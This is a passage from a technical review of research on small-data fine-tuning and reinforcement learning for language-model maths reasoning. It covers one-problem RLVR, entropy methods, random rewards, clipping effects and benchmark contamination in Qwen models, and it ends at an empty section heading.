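The 1,000 English traces can't have taught the model Swahili, so the gain of nearly 17 points must draw on Swahili it already knew. Pretraining also seems to set the ceiling, since Telugu and Swahili were the weakest languages before fine-tuning and stayed about 25 points behind all the others afterwards. These differences come from how well the model understands the question in each language, though, not from how much mathematics it knows.

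Heavier training can damage that knowledge. DeepSeek's distilled Qwen2.5-14B, trained on 800,000 samples in English and Chinese, scored 22.4% in both Telugu and Swahili, far below the instruction-tuned model. The study attributes this to forgetting, which training on a small dataset mostly avoids.

### Habits as well as knowledge

Under the LIMO hypothesis, pretraining supplies the knowledge and the examples demonstrate careful problem-solving. Models may also differ in the problem-solving habits they have before they see any examples. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, using Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target.

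Gandhi and colleagues trained two models of the same size, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, with the same reinforcement learning. Both started with low scores, but Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only about 30%. They looked for four behaviors in the models' answers: verifying results, backtracking, setting subgoals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed these behaviors before the training, while Llama mostly did not.

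They then fine-tuned Llama on a small set of Countdown solutions that displayed the habits, a step they call priming, and repeated the reinforcement learning. The primed Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Placeholder text of the same length did not help, which rules out length alone as the cause. Solutions with wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones if they showed the same habits, which matches the finding that s1-style fine-tuning tolerates wrong answers.

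Countdown needs little knowledge beyond arithmetic, so differences in mathematical knowledge are unlikely to explain the gap between the two families. Gandhi and colleagues changed the habits themselves and then saw the gains, which is stronger evidence than a correlation between two families. But they tested only one game and 3-billion-parameter models, and the gains came from reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on long traces teaches the habits directly, so a model may need them less beforehand.

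Gandhi and colleagues also got the improvement by continuing Llama's pretraining on mathematical web text filtered for the four habits. *OctoThinker* (2025) took this much further with mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data. It trained Llama models on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more at a falling rate, in three variants with different kinds of step-by-step solutions. The paper reports that the models then responded to reinforcement learning as well as Qwen did.

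The 220 billion tokens are about 47,000 times as much text as the s1K set that Muennighoff and colleagues used. If small interventions work only after that preparation, they depend on a much larger training step done beforehand. Model families also respond differently to other interventions. A later search for opening words that elicit reasoning found no effective cue for Llama-3.1-8B, and research on reinforcement learning with very few problems finds that the result depends on how well the model's existing abilities match the task.

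### Self-correction during pretraining

If the habits come from pretraining, they should appear before any later training. Researchers at Essential AI tested this in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025). They put deliberate errors into chains of thought and checked whether a model that continued from them still reached the right answer. They repeated the test on versions of the same model saved at different points in pretraining.

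Self-correction appeared early in pretraining and improved steadily as training went on. OLMo2-7B, an open model, showed it on all six tasks after 4 trillion tokens. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning does not create self-correction from nothing.

It is weaker evidence that base models check their own work, because the researchers supplied the error and a model can get the right answer by ignoring a faulty step without noticing the fault. Recovering from a planted mistake is also different from finding one's own. Zeng and colleagues found that even trained reasoning models seldom find their own mistakes when forced to continue.

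### Measuring knowledge in advance

The LIMO hypothesis risks being circular. If a model fails after 800 examples, defenders of the hypothesis can say that the model lacked the knowledge, and if it clearly had the knowledge, they can blame the examples. The Qwen test partly avoids this problem, because Ye and colleagues could point to improvements in Qwen2.5's data that did not depend on the fine-tuning results. But almost any account of language models predicts that more and better mathematics in pretraining will improve a model's mathematics. LIMO's more specific claim is that there is a threshold of knowledge, and the test does not locate it.

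A stricter test would measure several models before fine-tuning, predict which will gain most, and only then train them all on the same examples. The simplest measurement is repeated sampling. Ye and colleagues selected problems by giving a distilled model 32 attempts at each, and they could give the student the same number before training. Li, Cao and colleagues compared extra attempts with fine-tuning, and their results suggest that this measurement would be informative.

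However, a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has about a 72% chance of failing all 32, so the test would usually miss the ability. Ruling out a 1% success rate with 95% confidence takes about 300 failed attempts per problem. Even then, zero successes could mean either that the model lacks a method or that it knows every step but never combines them.

Testing the steps separately would help tell these apart. For the problem about $S_n$, one could ask a model to write $\sqrt{(2k-1)^2 + a_k^2}$ as the side of a triangle, to find the shortest path between two points, and to factor 289. If a model passes all three tests but never solves the whole problem, it has the knowledge the LIMO hypothesis requires, and long traces should help it, while a model that fails them should gain little. Habits need a separate measurement, such as a count of verification and backtracking in the starting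 model's answers, as in Gandhi and colleagues' work, or the model's success rate with planted errors.

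## Reinforcement learning on a single maths problem

The s1 and LIMO datasets contain hundreds of complete solutions by stronger models, so a student model could learn methods or habits from them. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) supplies only problems and final answers, so the student has much less to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used just one problem with a numerical answer. Training on it raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Alibaba's 1.5-billion-parameter base model for mathematics, from 36.0% to 73.6%. Training on 1,209 problems, including that one, gave the same score.

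### How one problem fills a training run

The 1,209 problems were a random sample from DeepScaleR, a public collection of about 40,000 competition problems. To rank them, Wang, Yang and colleagues first trained the model on all of them for 500 steps. For each problem $i$ they recorded the share of correct answers in each of the $E$ passes through the data, and scored the problem by how much that share varied:

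$$v_i = \text{var}(s_{i,1}, \dots, s_{i,E})$$

A problem scores zero if the model always solves it or never solves it. The researchers then went back to the untrained model and trained it on a single problem from the ranking.

Each training step uses 128 copies of the same question, and the model writes eight answers to each copy. That makes 1,024 answers per step and about 2 million over a full run of 2,000 steps. The method needs less data than ordinary RLVR but no less computation, and Wang, Yang and colleagues say it may need more.

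The training minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + 0.001\,L_{\text{KL}} - 0.001\,H$$

Together, the policy and KL terms are the GRPO objective that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, with the sign reversed. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the label and 0 otherwise. $H$ is the average entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is high when several tokens are plausible at each point. Subtracting it encourages varied answers.

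### The sail problem

In the top-ranked problem, the pressure $P$ of wind on a sail varies jointly as the sail's area $A$ and the cube of the wind's velocity $V$. At 8 miles per hour, the pressure on 2 square feet is 4 pounds. The model must find the velocity that gives 32 pounds on 4 square feet. Putting the first set of numbers into $P = kAV^3$ gives $k = 1/256$, so $V^3 = 2048$ and $V \approx 12.70$. The dataset's answer, 12.8, is slightly wrong.

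The untrained model could nearly solve this problem. It usually got every step right up to the cube root, and 57.8% of its 128 attempts gave 12.7 or 12.70, while only 6.3% gave the label, 12.8. At that rate, about 64 of the first 1,024 answers would earn a reward, and they would differ from the majority only by a rounding error. Replacing the label with 12.7 made little difference to the best MATH-500 score (73.4%, against 74.8% with 12.8). Badly wrong labels lowered the score more. It was 57.0% when the label was 4, which the model could learn to give, and 64.4% when the label was a large number that the model never guessed, still far above the untrained model's score.

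### One problem against 1,209

The table gives average scores over six benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025, 40 problems from the AMC (an easier American contest), 272 undergraduate science problems from Minerva Math, and 675 olympiad problems. The one-problem results use the sail problem. The last column shows the gap recovered, relative to the model trained on all 1,209 problems.

| Starting model | Untrained | 1 problem | 4 problems | 1,209 problems | Gap recovered by 1 problem |
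|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.5% | 42.8% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 16.5% | 22.0% | 65% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 19.8% | 65% |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen, 1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 46.8% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct | 35.6% | 37.1% | not reported | 38.2% | 58% |

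Training on one problem came closest to matching the full set on the two base models that Alibaba had specialised in mathematics. The percentages for Llama and the instruction-tuned Qwen mean little, since even the full set added less than 3 points. Training on another problem, about a circle and a line, raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score to 35.7%. Training on both problems raised it to 36.6%, about the same as training on 7,500 problems from the MATH training set (36.7%).

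These scores are somewhat inflated because Wang, Yang and colleagues used the test problems to choose which version of the model to report. They saved a copy every 20 steps and reported the one with the best average on the six benchmarks. This matters most for unstable runs, such as those on Llama, where accuracy usually started to fall before step 200.

Training on one problem only brought the base model up to the level of an ordinary instruction-tuned model. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 35.6% without any of this training. The base model did not become a reasoning model that writes for thousands of tokens, and both training and tests capped answers at 3,072 tokens. Its answers did become somewhat more reflective. Words such as "recheck", which the base model already used, became more common after about 1,250 steps on a single problem, but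 slightly rarer when training used all 1,209 problems.

### Almost any problem works

Wang, Yang and colleagues trained on 14 of the problems, one at a time, taken from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking. Twelve of them raised the best MATH-500 score by between 28 and 38 points. The problem with the lowest variance of all added 36.2, nearly as much as the sail problem's 38.0, so the method does not depend on choosing a highly ranked problem. The other two were a problem with a wrong label, which added 18 points, and one that was too hard for the model, which added 9. The model almost never earned a reward on either.

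Training on one problem also improved scores in other subjects. After training on the circle problem, a geometry problem, the model's score on MATH-500's number theory questions rose from 24.2% to 83.9%. Training on one number theory problem raised that score to only 66.1%, while training on a precalculus problem raised it to 82.3%. The circle problem also raised accuracy on a set of easy school science questions from 48.0% to 55.8%, while training on all 1,209 problems lowered it to 42.2%. A geometry problem can't teach number theory, so either the model already knew the number theory or the training fixed something that affected all its answers.

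### Improvement after the problem is solved

The model got its training problem right almost every time within the first 100 steps, but it kept improving on the benchmarks, which Wang, Yang and colleagues call post-saturation generalization. Training on the sail problem raised its average score by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540, and training on the circle problem raised it by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. By step 1,860 the model's answer to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with gibberish in several languages, but its answers to the MATH-500 questions were still readable and 74% of them were correct.

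This is odd because GRPO learns from differences between answers. When all eight answers in a group are correct, every advantage is zero and the policy term has no effect. If one of the eight is wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct answer gets +0.38, so a rare mistake has a strong effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues argue that the entropy term keeps causing such mistakes by pushing the model to vary its answers. They found that the policy term did not shrink to zero after step 100.

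They conjecture that the two terms work together. The entropy term makes the model try new ways of writing a solution, and the policy term suppresses the ones that lead to a wrong answer. Around step 1,300 the model was indeed writing longer solutions to the sail problem in a wider range of styles. Without the entropy term, the benchmark scores barely improved after step 150. Adding it raised the average by 2.3 points, and sampling at a temperature of 1.0 added another 0.8. These gains are small, and Wang, Yang and colleagues leave a rigorous test to later work.

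The experiments ruled out "grokking" as an explanation. In grokking, a neural network memorises its training data and starts to do well on new data only much later, and this depends heavily on weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Here, weight decay made almost no difference, as training with the policy term alone gave 71.8% on MATH-500 and adding weight decay gave 71.4%.

### How much of the gain is format

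A model can score badly because it doesn't present its answer properly. The checker looks for a final answer inside a box command, which the prompt asks for, and the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B wrote one for only about 60% of MATH-500 questions. Its accuracy rose along with that share:

| Training step | Answers with a box | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.6% | 36.0% |
| 20 | 83.6% | 53.8% |
| 60 | 97.4% | 69.8% |
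| 500 | 96.6% | 70.4% |
| 1,860 | 94.2% | 74.0% |

Almost 90% of the improvement came in the first 60 steps, while the model was learning to box its answers. Learning this format seems to have meant learning to finish a solution and stop. About 40% of the untrained model's responses ended in repetition, against about 2% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Repetition is a likelier problem than missing boxes, because the untrained model was not solving the problems and merely leaving its answers unboxed. When Wang, Yang and colleagues had QwQ-32B look for a correct answer anywhere in its responses, it found one in only 35.8% of cases.

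To measure this effect, they trained the model on the sail problem with a reward for any answer that the checker could read, right or wrong. The average over the six benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 29.2%, against 35.0% with the normal reward, so about two thirds of the gain needed no information about correctness. The remaining 5.8 points depended on having a suitable problem. When they reduced the sail problem to its hardest step, calculating the cube root of 2,048, the average reached only 30.0%.

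As a control without training, Wang, Yang and colleagues put the sail problem in the prompt as a worked example, with a solution that the model had generated itself. This raised the average for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 22.4% to 37.4%, an increase equal to 84% of the gain from reinforcement learning on the same problem with a million sampled answers. The 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 25.5%, an increase equal to 45% of its gain from reinforcement learning. Alibaba's four standard worked examples did much worse, and on the larger model they gave a slightly lower average than no examples.

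### Raising entropy and lowering it

Wang, Yang and colleagues also removed the policy term and trained on entropy alone, which used no reward and only pushed the model towards less certain predictions. In 20 steps on the sail problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 63.4%. With further training it fell to zero as the output became random.

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Entropy Minimization*, did the opposite with the same sail problem. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to make its next-token probabilities more concentrated, by minimising

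$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

where $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$ of the model's own answer. The loss contains no label or reward. After 10 steps, MATH-500 had risen from 53.0% to 78.8%, about the same as after 1,000 steps of one-problem RLVR (78.6% in their comparison). The average fell again with more steps, because the model became overconfident.

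These figures are peak scores. Across 16 random seeds with identical settings, the average score on four mathematics benchmarks could differ by a factor of two, and Gao and colleagues chose their training temperature partly because it gave higher peaks. The method isn't entirely label-free, because selecting a problem by how inconsistently the model solves it requires knowing the answer. The effect also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B's score rose only from 23.6% to 24.3%, and the score of a model already trained with reinforcement learning fell from 44.1% to 39.1%.

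Making a model less certain and making it more certain both help, which is hard to explain if the training teaches it mathematics. A simpler explanation is that the Qwen2.5-Math base models start in a fragile state, often rambling or repeating themselves, and that several different small interventions can correct this. Wang, Yang and colleagues suspect that format explains their entropy-only result, because its training curve resembles that of the format reward. Gao and colleagues similarly describe their own method as shaping the model's distribution rather than teaching it.

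### Selected problems and critiques

Two other projects reduced the data less drastically or in a different way. Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *LIMR*, used reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 8,523 competition problems, then looked for the subset that mattered. Over $K$ passes through the data, they compared $r_{ik}$, the average reward for problem $i$ in pass $k$, with $m_k$, the average over all problems in that pass:

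$$\text{score}_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (m_k - r_{ik})^2}{\sum_k (1 - m_k)^2}$$

A problem scores close to 1 if the model learns it at the same pace as everything else. Filtering for scores above 0.6 left 1,389 problems.

| Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Average with AMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 52.4% | 40.5% |
| Fine-tuning on s1's 1,000 traces | 15.8% | 55.8% | 38.0% |
| Fine-tuning on LIMO's 817 traces | 15.8% | 65.0% | 45.7% |
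| RLVR, random 1,389 problems | 25.8% | 66.0% | 49.4% |
| RLVR, selected 1,389 problems | 32.5% | 78.0% | 58.1% |
| RLVR, all 8,523 problems | 32.5% | 76.6% | 57.0% |

Selection matters much more here than in the one-problem experiments, where the same model reached 40.2% with 16 random problems and 42.5% with the 16 top-ranked ones. But as with the sail problem, Li, Zou and Liu could find the good subset only after training on the full set, so selection saves no training the first time.

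They conclude that reinforcement learning is more data-efficient than fine-tuning for models of this size. The comparison may be unfair to fine-tuning. Wang, Yang and colleagues give the context length of the Qwen2.5-Math models as 4,096 tokens, while the examples in s1K average about 4,700, so many of the traces would not have fitted and the models couldn't have learned much from them.

Wang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning*, trained models on a single problem without reinforcement learning. Ten open models wrote 100 solutions to the sail problem, and seven commercial models, including OpenAI's o1, each critiqued every solution. Filtering left 600 critiques. The student model learned to write the critique from the problem and an attempted solution. The method came from *Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025), which had used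 50,000 examples.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuning on 600 solutions | One-problem RLVR | 600 critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 21.1% | 18.5% | 33.8% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.3% | 22.9% | 40.2% | 42.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 15.4% | 19.0% | 21.7% |

These are averages over the same six benchmarks. Fine-tuning on the critiques did about as well as reinforcement learning and took 5 GPU-hours instead of more than 120. Ordinary fine-tuning on 600 correct solutions to the same problem made every model worse. Wang, Nie and colleagues used 500 separate problems to choose the final version of each model, which is sounder than using the test sets.

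However, the student received more information than "one problem" suggests. The 600 critiques average 614 tokens, so they contain about 370,000 tokens of explanation from much stronger models, covering many different mistakes. This training is closer to distillation than to learning from a single-number reward, and its results are weaker evidence of what the student already knew.

Wang, Nie and colleagues also include a more careful measurement of the untrained models by Hochlehnert and colleagues. It puts Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 32.2% on the six benchmarks, while Wang, Yang and colleagues had measured 22.4%. Against the higher figure, the gain from one-problem RLVR shrinks from 17.8 points to 8.0. This probably understates the gain, because the trained model might also score higher in Hochlehnert and colleagues' set-up, but it again suggests that much of the gain depends on how well an untrained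 model handles a particular prompt.

### Where one problem is not enough

Most of these results come from Qwen models on mathematics. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested whether they hold elsewhere. Their hypothesis is that minimal training works when there is strong "model-task alignment", meaning that the model can already do the task fairly often. They measure this before training with pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ answers is correct. If a model solves a problem in $c$ of $n$ attempts, the estimate for that problem is

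$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance of drawing $k$ attempts that all failed.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps, either on one problem selected by reward variance or on a full dataset. They trained on maths problems for the maths tests and on logic puzzles for the others. SynLogic is a set of 35 types of logic puzzle. The middle four rows are categories of KOR-Bench, a benchmark meant to test reasoning that doesn't rely on prior knowledge.

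| Task | Qwen, untrained | Qwen, one problem | Qwen, full set | Llama, untrained | Llama, one problem | Llama, full set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.8% | 65.2% | 71.0% | 32.5% | 30.3% | 38.6% |
| Operation | 27.2% | 69.2% | 82.4% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Counterfactual | 17.2% | 38.4% | 79.6% | 86.4% | 88.8% | 88.8% |
| Logic | 8.0% | 8.0% | 46.4% | 28.8% | 19.2% | 34.4% |
| Puzzle | 0.8% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 15.6% |
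| SynLogic | 1.5% | 0.8% | 42.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 21.0% |

Wu, Wang and colleagues classify Qwen as well aligned with mathematics, and both models as well aligned with Operation and Counterfactual. Reinforcement learning on a single problem helped in nearly all of those cases and in none of the others. Neither model showed signs of having memorised the Operation and Counterfactual questions, so the effect does not require having seen the test questions in pretraining.

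The selected logic puzzle was a poor choice for this test. Qwen had to fill in the missing digits of an equation and never succeeded during training, so it could learn nothing from the reward. The lack of progress on SynLogic is therefore unsurprising, but the 42-point gain on Operation is puzzling, because it can't have come from learning which answers were correct. One possible explanation is a change in how the model presents its answers.

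Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore added two easier puzzles, on sorting words and checking brackets, which Qwen initially solved in 5 and 1 of 16 attempts respectively. Within a few dozen training steps it solved each of them reliably, and it improved on other puzzles of the same type but not on other types. This is the clearest contrast with mathematics, where training on a geometry problem improved results in number theory.

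The alignment measure is also less clear-cut than the hypothesis. Wu, Wang and colleagues judge alignment from pass@$k$ curves but don't state a cut-off. They class Qwen as well aligned with Counterfactual, where it starts at 17.2%, but Llama as poorly aligned with MATH-500, where it starts at 32.5%. Without a cut-off, it is hard to predict the result for a new model and task, although measuring alignment before training at least makes a prediction possible, which the LIMO hypothesis did not.

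The results support a limited version of the claim that the base model already had the ability. When a base model can occasionally solve a type of problem, training on a single example is often enough to make it do so much more reliably, even though the example supplies almost no knowledge. Much of the improvement may be in finishing answers cleanly. Reinforcement learning can do more than this, as the logic puzzles show. Training on thousands of easy puzzles raised Qwen's score on SynLogic from 1.5% to 42.6%, while training on one puzzle did nothing. The extra puzzles may have taught Qwen new methods, or given it enough solvable examples of each type to strengthen methods it rarely used. Comparing final scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

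## Random rewards and test problems seen in pretraining

When Wang, Yang and colleagues trained a model on a single problem, about two thirds of the gain remained even when the reward ignored whether the answer was right. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a model on a large problem set with rewards that were random or favoured wrong answers, and it still improved a lot on MATH-500. Other researchers then found that Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models had probably seen many of the MATH-500 problems during pretraining, so some of the gain may be recall.

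### Rewards that ignore the right answer

Shao and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that scored 49.4% on MATH-500 in their set-up. They trained it with GRPO for 300 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 answers per problem, and varied only the reward rule.

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Share of the gain from correct rewards |
|---|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 | 100% |
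| it matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 | 93% |
| it matches a common wrong answer | 24.1 | 83% |
| a coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 | 74% |
| it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 | 47% |

For the third rule, they kept only the problems where the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving that answer. They suggest this works because many of the wrong labels are close to the right answer, as with 12.8 and 12.7 in the sail problem, and because the model must still produce an answer the checker can read.

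The ranking depends on when training stops. At step 150, the model trained with the answer-box reward was at 71.4% and the coin-flip model was at 65.0%, but the answer-box model lost about 8 points by step 300. Random rewards also worked when they were rare. With a reward probability of one in a thousand, or about one reward per step of 1,024 answers, the model still eventually gained 15 to 20 points. With a probability of zero, nothing changed.

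On AIME 2024, correct rewards added 15.3 points, and the coin-flip and wrong-answer rewards added 10.2 each. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than all the models in the study, correct rewards clearly did better, and the others changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

The effect mostly disappeared outside the Qwen family. Two OLMo2 models from the Allen Institute for AI improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama models gained little or got worse with uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues also repeated one-problem RLVR on these models and, with few exceptions, found no gain. Even within the Qwen family, the 1.5-billion-parameter math model responded to random rewards more slowly than the 7-billion-parameter one.

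### How clipping turns noise into a push

If the reward is a coin flip, the advantage that GRPO gives an answer doesn't depend on the answer and averages zero. So without clipping, the expected change in any answer's probability is zero.

Clipping upsets this balance. The model makes eight updates on each batch of answers, so its probabilities drift away from those it had when it wrote them. Let $\rho$ be a token's current probability divided by its original one, with a clipping threshold of 0.2. Shao and colleagues show that the average push on the token is then proportional to

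$$\begin{cases} +\mu & \text{if } \rho < 0.8 \\ 0 & \text{if } 0.8 \le \rho \le 1.2 \\ -\mu & \text{if } \rho > 1.2 \end{cases}$$

where $\mu$ is a positive number. Above 1.2, clipping cancels the push from a positive advantage but not from a negative one, so only the downward push remains. Below 0.8 the reverse happens.

Clipping therefore pulls a token's probability back once it has moved by more than a fifth of its starting value. A token that starts at 85% can never reach the upper limit of 102%, so random updates can raise its probability freely, but clipping resists a fall below 68%. For a token that starts at 2%, clipping resists a rise above 2.4% or a fall below 1.6%. Over many steps, the model should become more likely to do whatever it already tended to do.

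Shao and colleagues tested this by turning clipping off. With clipping, the average probability of the model's tokens rose and accuracy improved by about 21 points. Without it, they saw no reliable improvement in 650 steps, although runs with some random seeds reached high accuracy by chance. They present the mechanism as a conjecture and say other factors may contribute.

### The habit of reasoning in code

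If random rewards strengthen existing habits, they should help only models whose habits are good. Shao and colleagues found a good habit in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers even though it couldn't run the code. Asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, correctly predicted the output as 10.816653826391969, and then gave the exact answer, $3\sqrt{13}$. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they included code and 28.0% when they didn't.

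Training with the uninformative rewards raised the share of answers containing code to about 90% or more. Averaged over the rewards, 58% of the improvement came from questions where the model switched from ordinary language to code. With correct rewards, code use rose and then fell again as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language, so correct rewards seem to have taught it more than just to use code.

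To test whether code causes the improvement, they forced each answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | MATH-500 normally | With the forced opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% |

One fixed sentence raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 15 points, compared with 21.4 points from training with random rewards. The same sentence greatly lowered the score of the general Qwen2.5-7B, which did worse when it used code.

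Code explains only part of the gain. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing Python, rewarding boxed answers stopped helping, but rewarding wrong answers worked as well as before on MATH-500. Less repetition may account for some of the remaining gain. The starting score is also unusually easy to raise. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post by the same group, an irrelevant prompt raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 19.4 points over Alibaba's default prompt, nearly as much as training with random rewards did.

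### Completing test questions from memory

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argue that random rewards mainly help Qwen models recall test problems. They gave models only the beginning of each question to complete. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the MATH-500 question word for word (it asks how many such $n$ make $2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power) and correctly answered 7. Llama-3.1-8B generated a different question.

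The table gives the share of questions that each of the four base models completed exactly after seeing the first 60% of the text. LiveMathBench is a benchmark with regular new editions, and the table uses the May 2025 edition.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-14B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 43.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 48.2% | 0.0% |
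| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The sharp drop between AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 is very hard to explain without leakage, because the two exams have the same style. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also counted correct final answers. Given 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of MATH-500 correctly and 2.0% of LiveMathBench. Llama answered 2.4% of MATH-500 correctly, but that comparison means little because it solved only 1.6% of the complete questions in the same set-up.

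They also found that Qwen's base models do much worse when the prompt is wrapped in a chat template, the markers that instruction-tuned models expect around a question. On complete MATH-500 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. Shao and colleagues' model reached 70.8% after training with random rewards, so that training may have done little more than undo the damage from the prompt format. Training with correct rewards raised the score to 78.5%, higher than the base model's score without the template.

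Some of what the template suppresses is memory, since it also lowered accuracy on the truncated questions from 53.6% to 20.2%. But it must suppress something else too, because it lowered the same model's score on the new LiveMathBench problems from 9.5% to 5.8%, averaged over 16 samples.

Leakage can look like elicitation when a model has stored a test problem and its solution but fails to produce the solution under a particular prompt. An intervention that changes only the format, or makes the model's most likely continuations even more likely, then raises the score without teaching the model any mathematics. The answer was already in the model, but the model may be remembering that problem rather than using a general method.

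### Freshly generated arithmetic

To test the rewards without leakage, Wu, Zhang and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions with 1 to 20 steps. They trained on 700 problems and tested on 300 others, once with 5-step expressions and once with 10-step ones. Since the answers are long decimals that a model almost never matches exactly, they gave partial credit. For a model's answer $a$ and the true value $b$, the reward was

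$$r = 1 - 0.5\,\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\,\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\delta},\,1\right)$$

where $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. An answer of 100.4 when the true value is 100 earns about 0.80.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards, which raised its average reward above the untrained model's best of 16 attempts. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on 5-step problems, and these faded on 10-step problems. Rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, but its average reward never passed its own best of 16 attempts.

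Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude that this rules out Qwen's mathematical strength as the reason random rewards work. That conclusion is too strong. Long decimal arithmetic is a narrow task, and a habit of writing Python may not help much with it when the model can't run the code. A model with no useful habit to strengthen would fail this test whether or not it had memorised MATH-500. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in benchmark questions, which it couldn't do by recalling stored answers. But it stopped using code when they retold the questions with a different story. The model may have memorised types of question and the method for each, which is somewhere between recall and reasoning.

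Wu, Zhang and colleagues also base their explanation on clipping. They argue that the tokens of a memorised answer already have high probabilities, so random rewards reinforce them. They disagree with Shao and colleagues mainly about whether the reinforced behaviour is recalling memorised answers or reasoning in code.

### The revised paper and later work

Shao and colleagues revised their paper in February 2026. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version, but attribute the gains to clipping in the new abstract. They also warn there that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements". In the ICML 2026 summary, they recommend random-reward runs as a control in future studies. Neither the abstract nor the summary mentions leaked test problems, so neither directly addresses the contamination study.

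Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both explanations. They derive an upper limit on the effect of clipping, show that this limit shrinks with the size of the training step, and conclude that the effect is too small to teach the model anything. They argue that clipping makes the model's outputs less varied, but that this alone doesn't improve accuracy. They also report gains from random rewards on Llama and QwQ models, which contradicts Shao and colleagues' results. QwQ is another Alibaba model, so the Llama gains are the stronger evidence against contamination as the full explanation.

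*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers that switch a model towards memorised answers. Scaling particular components can raise or lower the performance that the paper attributes to contamination. However, the paper counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions the model solved by switching to code.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to test what a model has learned at different points in pretraining. In one table of 12 saved versions of a model, correct rewards improved 11 versions in both runs. Random rewards raised performance in 28 of 96 runs and lowered it in 59, and no version changed significantly after correction for multiple tests.

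*What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?* (Gao, 2026) argues that subtracting the random-reward score from the correct-reward score gives a biased estimate of what the reward contributes, because it mixes that contribution with the effect of making a model more consistent. The October 2026 review *Checking the Checkers* calls the cause of the random-reward gains an open question because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

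### Which earlier results could be recall

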